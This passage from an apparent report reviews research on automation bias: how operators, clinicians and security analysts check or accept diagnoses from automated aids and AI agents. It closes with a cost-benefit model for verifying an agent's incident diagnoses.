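The students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely when everything seemed normal, opening 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the other students. When the aid first missed a fault in the test itself, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and followed the wrong diagnosis about as often. The aid had already missed two faults during the test for both groups when it gave that diagnosis.

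Bahner and colleagues think people should decide separately how much to trust each function of a system, since the system may do one job well and another badly. For incident work, the finding suggests that an engineer whose agent misses an outage may watch the dashboards more closely afterwards but still accept the agent's next diagnosis without checking it.

### Lack of sleep

Many incidents, like the one at Kiro at 2:33 AM, happen at night, when operators may be tired. In an experiment the Berlin group published in 2011, people checked an automated diagnosis more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 AM, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, at the end of the second session, which was the day session for half of the students and the night session for the others.

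Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. At night the students also opened more of the necessary readings (97% versus 92%) and spent about three seconds longer on each diagnosis. They reported greater effort and responded more slowly to the icon on the screen. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care, which made them do worse at less important work. They add that this may hold only when people do not have too much else to do.

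The result shows that tiredness need not lead to complacency, and that rested people in a quiet laboratory can accept a wrong diagnosis quite often. It is not evidence that on-call engineers check well at night, because the students had prepared to stay up for a paid experiment, whereas a pager may wake an engineer who wants to go back to sleep and has customers waiting.

### Simulated flights and a simpler aid

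American psychologists had found high error rates with a much simpler task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a study with 80 students. She conducted it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught any wrong instruction by looking at another part of the same screen.

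The aid gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six. On average, students underestimated the aid's reliability, judging that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently follow a particular instruction from an aid even when they have doubts about the aid in general.

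The aid also failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for those without it. As in the Berlin experiments, the aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and those without it to about 84.

The flight students followed about 65% of the wrong advice, a far higher share than in most of the AutoCAMS experiments. They had much less training, with only two five-minute practice runs after their instructions. They also had little time to check, because a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to say how much each factor contributed.

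Skitka then asked whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it and give it too little weight. In three further studies, students read about an emergency in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed. In one, they were piloting a twin-engine aircraft, and each source indicated a fault in a different engine. The text stated how reliable each source was. The students showed no general preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people made errors in the simulator because they did not look for the other evidence. This fits the Berlin finding that only one student in 11 knowingly overruled the readings. However, a written scenario removes both the effort of finding the evidence and the time pressure.

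When one source in the scenarios called for action and the other reported that all was well, students often favoured action, even if the source recommending it was less reliable. In a scenario about a nuclear reactor, this preference was strongest when failing to shut down could release radioactivity. An operator who accepts an agent's proposed restart may therefore do so partly because they prefer to act, not only because of the diagnosis.

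### Pilots and two-person crews

Skitka also compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, nor did adding "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Teaching them about the errors helped somewhat. In the pairs, one student pressed all the buttons while the other helped monitor the display and worked through arithmetic problems. This setup resembles an incident call on which several people can see the summary and each has something else to do, though it differs from an independent review by a second engineer.

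Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, so it may reflect other differences between the pilots.

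The pilots' memories were also unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" signs of a problem that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. The Berlin students who reported a normal flow of nitrogen made a similar mistake. An engineer who sincerely recalls that the logs supported an agent's diagnosis may also be recalling what the logs would have shown if the diagnosis were right. A post-incident review therefore needs the original readings as well as the engineer's account.

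The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency. Expertise does not seem to remove the problem, but these findings do not show that experts and beginners are equally likely to miss a particular error. The review also found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This may happen during a serious incident, when an operator has to read the agent's summary while answering managers, updating customers and watching for further failures.

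### From the simulator to an on-call team

None of these experiments tested engineers with an AI agent, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

Checking was unusually easy in AutoCAMS. The students had just learned a short list of possible faults and knew which readings would distinguish them. Evidence that clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis was always available. An engineer has no such list, and often has to think of another explanation before finding the evidence against a diagnosis. Palcuie could do this only because he had seen the same outage before. Incomplete checking is therefore likely to be more common in live operations than among these students, even if the engineers are just as conscientious.

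Engineers also have some advantages over the students: they know their own systems, have to live with the consequences of a bad repair, and see their agents make mistakes far more often. If one observed failure makes people check more carefully, frequent failures might keep engineers alert. But people learn only from failures they notice. A wrong repair in AutoCAMS left the alarm red, whereas in a live system a restart can clear the alarm even though the diagnosis was wrong, and the engineer then mistakes the agent's error for a success. The AutoCAMS simulation did not produce such false successes, so the experiments cannot show how they affect checking.

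The error rates from these experiments cannot be applied to other settings. Even within the same simulation, they range from 5% to about 75%, depending on the experiment and the students' earlier experience. Each AutoCAMS student also saw only one wrong diagnosis at the end of a session, so the result of 9 out of 44 is the number of people who followed one particular error. It does not mean that an engineer would accept a fifth of an agent's wrong diagnoses over a year.

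Manzey and colleagues also acknowledge that their laboratory sessions lasted only a few hours, while habits in real work form over months or years. Twenty correct diagnoses made no measurable difference to the error rate, but the agent at Kiro completes that many investigations in two or three days. After two hours with the aid, the students could still diagnose faults without it as well as before, and a little faster. This is somewhat reassuring about a single shift, but it does not address Palcuie's worry about engineers who have relied on an agent for most of their careers.

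## What happens when people work from AI predictions and written summaries

The aid in the Berlin experiments named a fault and gave no reasons. An AI agent usually gives the operator a conclusion, some selected evidence and an explanation that connects the two. Most experiments on how people use this kind of help come from medicine. Like an engineer reading telemetry, doctors and nurses have to judge what is wrong from partial readings and can compare a machine's answer with those readings.

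### Nurses who saw an AI's prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how an AI's predictions affect nurses and published the results in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They acted as staff who monitor patients remotely and judge who will soon need urgent care.

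Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. A chart always showed the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. The researchers compared four versions of the display:

- the chart alone
- the chart with a percentage, shown as a solid red bar, that predicted how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the chart with annotations that highlighted the readings the AI considered relevant
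- the chart with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale that went up to 10. Those who did well gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. The researchers in effect measured the gap between the two sets of ratings and compared it with the gap when participants had no AI.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These figures come from the researchers' own article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The university gives rounder numbers, a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

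A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is the gap between participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients. If participants without AI rate emergency patients three points higher, a loss of 100% would shrink that gap to zero. A loss of 120% would reverse it, so that participants worried slightly more about the non-emergency patients. This matches the AI Frontiers article by Morey and colleagues, who describe nurses consistently mistaking emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa, when predictions were misleading.

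The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom nurses without AI judged easily, so a nurse who ignored it on those patients would have done well. Seeing the wrong prediction removed the nurses' advantage, even though one might have expected their strengths to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses.

The figures describe the two extremes of the AI's performance. An algorithm that was seldom badly wrong could still help on average, as the aid did in AutoCAMS. The participants also knew they were reviewing old cases as part of a course activity, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how qualified staff behave.

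### Showing a conclusion and showing the evidence

Unlike a prediction of emergency care, which is a conclusion, an annotation on a rising heart rate is evidence that the nurse still has to interpret. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. They could still mislead because the AI had chosen what to highlight, and a nurse who looks at the highlighted readings may pay less attention to the rest.

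Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Performance fell sharply even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the red bar "swept everything else away". An agent's summary usually gives a diagnosis first and the evidence below it, much like the display that combined a prediction with annotations. The nurse study suggests that this evidence will often fail to correct a wrong diagnosis, even if the operator can see it without clicking. This is a reason to consider displays that show only the evidence.

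Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patients. They do not think that the nurses were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI, because their further analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The Berlin students who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction may have had the same problem. But a nurse who hardly glanced at the chart would also fail to recognise a wrong prediction, so the finding does not rule out that the nurses made less effort.

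Researchers also disagree about how much experience protects people from AI mistakes. Morey and colleagues maintain that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from them. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that experience does help. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

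| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference here, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) reports on a study of 223 physicians and nurses who assessed wounds, which also found that longer experience made people less susceptible to incorrect advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 91% of the time. Incorrect advice significantly reduced accuracy. An engineering team could therefore expect its senior members to catch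 more of an agent's errors, but it would be unwise to treat their approval as proof that the diagnosis is right.

### Wrong advice from a language model

These experiments used numbers, categories or highlights. Two recent trials tested what happens when prose written by a language model contains a serious error.

In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference works. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

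Three reviewers scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

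The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages show. Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole difference in first-choice diagnoses came from the three flawed cases, where accuracy would have been about 62%, or 29 points lower than with correct advice. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

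Physicians given flawed AI advice did considerably worse than those given good advice, even though all of them had 20 hours of training. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have done alone. It also does not measure the benefit of the training, since everyone had it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this design with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 AI-trained physicians. This time everyone received three flawed recommendations out of six. Half of the physicians also saw two warnings: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the ratings from the judgments of three other language models. Physicians who saw the warnings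 scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers tested the warnings together, so the benefit may have come from either.

Both trials had high error rates, but the best agents also misdiagnose about half of the incidents on some of the benchmarks. A bigger concern is that researchers chose the errors to be clinically significant, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to notice. The physicians also worked from written cases that did not change. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis has this limitation. During an incident, new telemetry keeps arriving and may contradict a wrong diagnosis before the operator acts on it.

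### Whether an explanation helps people catch errors

An explanation might make a diagnosis easier to check by telling the reader where to look. If an agent writes that memory filled up before the calls slowed down, an engineer can compare two graphs to see whether it did. But an explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis plausible enough that the reader sees no need to check it.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification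 for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's answer correct | Gain over working without AI | Followed the answer when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
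| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who read a page of wrong reasoning followed it about as often as those who saw a wrong answer with almost no reasoning, so the long explanation neither helped nor hindered them in catching errors.

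Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the output was correct, but the advantage was not significant when they compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most.

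There is also little sign that radiologists checked the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained errors, they followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the explanation was sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the explanation, in which case its errors did no harm.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of alternatives can narrow people's thinking instead of broadening it, because five named options seem complete and the reader stops looking for a sixth. That may explain the surprising 80% figure for the ranked list, but the three formats were wrong on different cases, and the step-by-step version on only four of the 20, so some of the difference may come from the cases. However, the on-call engineer whom OpsHarness gave three possible causes found that the third was right. That engineer could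 test each cause on the running system, while the radiologists had only the scan and a paragraph of text. A list probably helps more when the reader can rule out its items one by one.

Radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so asking engineers which style of summary they prefer may not show which one helps them catch mistakes. Radiologists also rejected good advice, and in every group they were less accurate than GPT-4 alone. Some of the doubt that protects people from wrong diagnoses also leads them to reject correct ones.

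*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases more accurately but did not help specialists. Biased output removed much of this improvement, and adding step-by-step explanations did not restore it.

### Confidence ratings and explanations of how an aid works

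A summary can also include the agent's confidence. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with 56 psychology students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid made 32 recommendations to turn left or right, 8 of which were wrong. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

Students who saw the confidence ratings followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for those who did not. The difference is not statistically significant. With so few students, the results are compatible with effects ranging from a small reduction in errors to an increase of about 25 percentage points. The experiment is therefore not evidence that confidence ratings are harmless, or that they help.

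The ratings may have been too similar to be useful. The aid showed confidence of 65% to 69% on the hardest problems, where it was wrong 41% of the time, and 75% to 80% on the easiest, where it was never wrong. A student would have had to notice a gap of about ten points to detect a very large difference in reliability. The traffic lights in Qazi and colleagues' trial were easier to read and came from models other than the one that gave the advice. Either feature might explain why those ratings seemed to work, although the tasks and participants were also different.

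Pharmer and colleagues had more success with a general explanation before the task began. In another experiment, they told 72 students that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. In an earlier study, the aid had ignored those rules, and students followed only 48% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which broke a rule they knew. With the new aid and the explanation, students followed 61%. They also followed fewer of its wrong recommendations, 68% compared with 85% in the earlier study. These were separate studies with different algorithms, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

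Other research is more favourable to explanations. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, who found that people and automation made considerably more accurate decisions together when people could see how the automation worked. Seeing how it worked also made people depend on it more. That helps when the automation is right, so average accuracy will look good if most of the advice is correct. The average doesn't show what happens in the few cases where the advice is wrong.

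Much of the disagreement may arise because some explanations are easier to test than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to corroborate, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. If an agent writes that "the error rate rose four minutes before the deployment", an engineer can check the claim in seconds. A coherent account of how a surge in demand overwhelmed the servers is harder to test because it can fit the graph and still be wrong, as in Palcuie's cache failure.

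### Reading a summary instead of its sources

An agent can link each claim to its source, as Kiro's agent does, but the operator has to open the link to check the claim. Web search provides some of the best measurements of how often people do this. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

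The data show that most people do not open a summary's sources when nothing obliges them to. The summary may not be the reason, because Google displays summaries more often for some kinds of question, and many of those questions may need no further reading. Someone who wants to know the height of a mountain also loses little if the answer is wrong. An on-call engineer is responsible for the outcome, has training in the subject and may know from memory that a claim cannot be right. We therefore cannot infer that engineers open 1% of an agent's links, or assume that they open most of them because the links are there.

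Opening a summary's linked sources would not reveal everything the summary leaves out. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that an analyst wrote with the model were more readable and consistent and took less effort. These analysts had also seen the incident, which gave them an advantage over someone who reads only a summary and its links.

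### Security analysts at work

Most evidence from live operations comes from people describing their own work. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, and all had used language models. The interviews averaged 79 minutes.

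Participants rated five risks of using language models. In almost every interview, they rated over-reliance highest, above invented facts and leaks of confidential data. They most feared that an analyst would trust a model's finding that nothing was wrong and miss a real attack. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The reasons participants gave for over-reliance included time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise, growing familiarity with the tool and feeling less personally responsible for decisions made with a machine.

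One manager described how a team might stop checking a model that they use every day and that works. "At one point, they skip the review, because it's easier", and they keep skipping it until the model is making decisions without anyone having noticed the change. This is a convincing account of how complacency could develop over months, but Thurner and colleagues class it as something participants expected rather than experienced.

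Participants also disagreed about explanations. Many wanted a model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its answer. One analyst replied that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer had noticed that a model can reason soundly and still be wrong. Others doubted that junior staff, whom models are supposed to help most, could check the answers, because they thought only experts can reliably spot a model's errors.

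The interviews probably understate how often people skip a check, because participants may not want to admit it to a researcher. They may also overstate the general concern about over-reliance, since the researchers supplied a list of risks that included it. Most participants thought language models were not yet ready to analyse incidents and used them more for reports and summaries of threats, so their experience is weak evidence about whether people accept an agent's diagnosis.

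In a study by Hahn and colleagues, two doctoral students spent six months on a multinational company's security team, observing its analysts and building language-model tools with them, including one for root cause analysis. The analysts were sceptical at first but later used the tools regularly. The students refined the tools in response to criticism, which may have made them more accurate and easier to check. Continued use shows that the analysts found the tools worthwhile, but not how often they caught a wrong answer. The students who observed the analysts had also helped build the tools.

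Two other field studies that Hahn and colleagues summarise suggest how analysts behave when they choose their own tools. Singh and colleagues followed 45 analysts for ten months and found that they mainly asked GPT-4 to help them interpret commands, scripts and telemetry, and seldom treated it as an authority on what to decide. Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied a tool that explained an AI's output to analysts at work, and found that the analysts made little use of it and that it did not improve their accuracy. An analyst who asks GPT-4 what a command does already has a question in mind, but an agent that investigates first gives operators an answer before they have formed their own. Operators who receive finished diagnoses may therefore behave differently from Singh's analysts.

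Research on AI agents that run networks and cloud services still relies on other fields for evidence about how people use AI predictions and summaries. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed work published up to late August 2026 and sorted it by type of evidence. They count studies of how people work with automation as evidence transferred from other domains, and warn against presenting a principle from another domain as if it had already been validated on a live agent.

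### What an acceptance rate can show

Companies can easily count how often operators accept an agent's diagnosis. A high rate may look like evidence of automation bias, but an operator who checks everything will also accept most diagnoses if most of them are right. The acceptance rate combines two quantities:

acceptance rate = (share of diagnoses that are right × how often operators accept right ones) + (share that are wrong × how often operators accept wrong ones)

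Two hypothetical teams each receive 100 diagnoses from their agents, 80 of them right. The first team checks carefully, and accepts 76 of the right diagnoses and 4 of the wrong ones. The second team checks nothing, but rejects a fifth of all diagnoses for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, such as a repair being inconvenient that evening. It accepts 64 right diagnoses and 16 wrong ones. Both teams accept 80% of diagnoses, but the second acts on four times as many wrong ones.

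Tajima's simulation of nurses who work with AI shows why this distinction matters. Its basic version estimates errors by multiplying how often people rely on the AI by how often the AI is wrong. This assumes that people rely on wrong advice as much as on right advice, so it gives 16 errors per 100 diagnoses for both teams. Other versions let people catch some of the wrong advice or make mistakes of their own when they override the AI. In practice, people vary widely in how much more often they follow right advice than wrong advice. Pharmer's students followed 75% of correct recommendations and 57% of wrong ones, while the radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed more than 90% of correct diagnoses and about 30% of wrong ones.

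How often people accept advice may not depend much on its quality. Tajima cites an experiment in which Yin and colleagues told members of the public how accurate a prediction model was. People who were told it was 60% accurate agreed with it about 75% of the time, and those told 95% agreed about 82% of the time. The task was to predict the outcome of speed dates, and engineers who see an agent's results every week may adjust more. Even so, engineers could not conclude from a steady acceptance rate that an agent was still as reliable as before.

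A company would have to know which accepted diagnoses were wrong to tell the careful team from the careless one. Its ordinary records don't reliably show this, because teams usually investigate further after rejecting a diagnosis but often stop after accepting one. The company could reinvestigate a random sample of accepted diagnoses, using telemetry from the time of the incident, and count how many the evidence contradicts.

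## What a check costs and what skipping it costs

A company could learn how often its operators accept wrong diagnoses by reinvestigating a sample of them, but not whether the operators should have checked more. An operator who spent half an hour verifying every diagnosis would accept few wrong ones, but would often keep customers waiting when the diagnosis was already correct. A company needs some idea of how much checking is worthwhile before it calls anyone complacent.

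### When a low rate of checking is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, and the best way to divide attention depends on how often each one fails and how serious a failure would be. Even someone who divides it perfectly will miss some failures because they are looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, an investigator would have to show that the person looked less often than the best rate. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their objection that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

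*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people with several tasks were most complacent about automation that was highly and constantly reliable. When they had only one task, reliability made no difference to their complacency. These results fit the view that people check less because checking takes time from other work, since a person with nothing else to do loses nothing by checking.

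Comparing people's monitoring with a calculated standard can also change whether the same behaviour is judged complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to monitor a simulated flight in which automation handles one of the tasks, and measures the efficiency of each person's strategy. In data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they improved over time. The paper describes this as inconsistent with complacency.

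### A rule for a single diagnosis

The same reasoning applies to an operator who has just received an agent's summary. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong
- *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss that the operator avoids by finding the error
- *c*, the cost of the check

The operator pays *c* for every check. The check saves *L* only if the diagnosis is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. The average saving is therefore *p* × *d* × *L*, and a check is worthwhile when

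*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The rule leaves out the harm of a check that leads someone to reject a correct diagnosis, as some radiologists did with diagnoses from GPT-4. It also treats checking as all or nothing, although an operator can look at one graph or spend an hour in the logs.

*L* is usually smaller than the total damage a wrong diagnosis can do. If the wrong repair fails visibly, the operator soon learns of the error anyway, and a check saves only the time until then. The engineer who blamed a database for a fault elsewhere found out within about half an hour. If the wrong repair relieves the symptoms for a while, the immediate loss may be close to zero, and most of *L* comes from later incidents.

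Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time (*p* = 0.1), a check catches 70% of its errors (*d* = 0.7) and the check takes 20 minutes (*c* = 20). An undetected error adds an hour to the operator's work that night (*L* = 60). The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 60 = 4.2 minutes, much less than the 20 minutes it takes, so the operator should skip it.

Suppose the uncorrected fault also causes three more incidents over the following months, each taking 150 minutes of the team's time. The loss from an undetected error is then 60 + 450 = 510 minutes, and the average saving from checking is 35.7 minutes, so the team should want the operator to check.

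| Over 100 diagnoses | Counting only the night of the incident | Counting later recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that checks reveal | 7 | 7 |
| Minutes saved per error revealed | 60 | 510 |
| Total minutes saved | 420 | 3,570 |
| Minutes spent on checks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Net result | 1,580 lost | 1,570 gained |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the decisive evidence is one click away and the check takes two minutes, it is worth making even for an operator who counts only that night, because it saves 4.2 minutes on average. If agents misdiagnose about half of the incidents, as they do on some benchmarks, the 20-minute check also takes slightly less time than the 21 minutes it saves on average that night.

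### Costs that fall on other people

In the example, the operator and the team both calculate correctly but reach opposite answers, because the operator spends time on the check while other people receive most of the benefit. Rotating on-call shifts makes this worse. If six people share the rotation equally, an operator can expect to handle only a sixth of the later trouble, or 75 of the 450 minutes. Adding that to the original hour raises the average saving to about 9.5 minutes, still less than the 20 minutes the check takes, so even an operator who considers their own future shifts would skip it.

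The usual performance measures favour skipping the check. Companies often judge incident work by the average time to mitigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that dashboards which assemble the evidence for each incident cut this time at Google by about 44%. Faster mitigation benefits customers. But the measure includes the time an operator spends on checks before the repair, and a recurrence three months later counts as a separate incident. A team could therefore improve its average by checking less, without noticing that it has more incidents as a result.

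Operators also have a better reason to hurry than the statistics. While a service is down, a 20-minute check takes up the operator's time and may leave thousands of customers without the service for 20 more minutes. Google gives the agents that add information to its alerts only about two minutes, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider any delay in mitigation harmful. Operators can take a reversible step first, such as returning to the previous release, and check the cause once service is restored, when the check takes only staff time. However, the alarm has stopped by then, and the operator may skip the check and go back to bed.

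The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this kind of choice the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People at work seldom have time to be as thorough as they would like, and on most days their shortcuts do no harm. When something goes wrong, an investigator may call the shortcut negligent, even though the operator had taken it many times before with everyone's approval. By the rule above, skipping the check is a good decision for the operator on all 100 nights, including the ten when the agent was wrong. A team that wants the operator to check has to make checking easier or give the operator more to gain from it, since asking for more care does neither.

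### Why experience may not correct the error rate

Operators seldom know *p*, and it is hard to estimate from experience because they see only some of the errors. When an operator accepts a wrong diagnosis and the alarm clears, the incident looks like a success for the agent.

A team that checks only some diagnoses can greatly underestimate how often the agent is wrong. Suppose it receives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong, and checks 200 at random. About 20 of those 200 are wrong, and the team catches 14. If it later discovers one in ten of the remaining 86 errors, it learns of about nine more. It then knows of 23 errors in 1,000 diagnoses and may conclude that the agent is wrong 2.3% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

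With *p* = 0.023 and the other numbers as before, a check takes 20 minutes and saves about 8 on average. The team would therefore stop checking, even though it counts all the time lost to recurrences. It would then learn of only about ten errors in the next 1,000 diagnoses, and the agent would appear to have improved.

The mistake is to count every unchecked diagnosis as correct. If the team instead divides the errors it found by the number of checks it made, it gets an error rate of 14 out of 200, or 7%. This is still too low because the checks miss some errors, but even at 7% a check would save about 25 minutes, so the team would keep checking. The method works only if the team randomly chooses which diagnoses to check. Operators normally check the ones that look suspicious, which would make the estimate too high, or the ones that are easy to check, which could make it too low.

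Even a series of properly verified successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)²⁰ chance of getting 20 diagnoses right in a row, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.14. An operator who checks 20 diagnoses and finds them all correct therefore has a result compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). In the team's example, a check is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 5.6%. Lowering the bound to that level would take about 52 verified successes in a row, or more than 17 hours of checking.

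This calculation assumes that a check never misses an error. If each check catches only 70% of errors, 20 checks that find no error are compatible with an error rate of about 20%. The calculation also assumes that the next incident resembles the previous ones, which is unsafe when an agent handles easy faults well and hard ones badly, as GPT-5 did on Cloud-OpsBench. Accuracy can also shift as the services around an agent change, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues list as a problem for Google's agents. Checks from last spring may therefore be poor evidence of today's error rate.

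### Whether carelessness reinforces itself

Psychologists have proposed that people gradually learn to stop checking an aid when it keeps succeeding. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a loop. When an aid gives correct advice, people trust it more and put less effort into checking. This usually has no bad consequences, especially when the aid is very reliable, so people conclude that they can check even less. Luedtke and Moebus call a similar idea "learned carelessness". Seeing the aid fail has the opposite effect, which Reichenbach and colleagues expected to be stronger than the effect of a success.

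Their AutoCAMS experiment offers little support for the theory, although it gave the loop a chance to develop. Students who received 20 correct diagnoses did not check significantly less over the two hours, and they made no more errors than those who received only five.

Students in another AutoCAMS experiment did check less over time, but they still opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. They cut back on readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues see this as an improvement in efficiency, because the students had learned which readings they needed.

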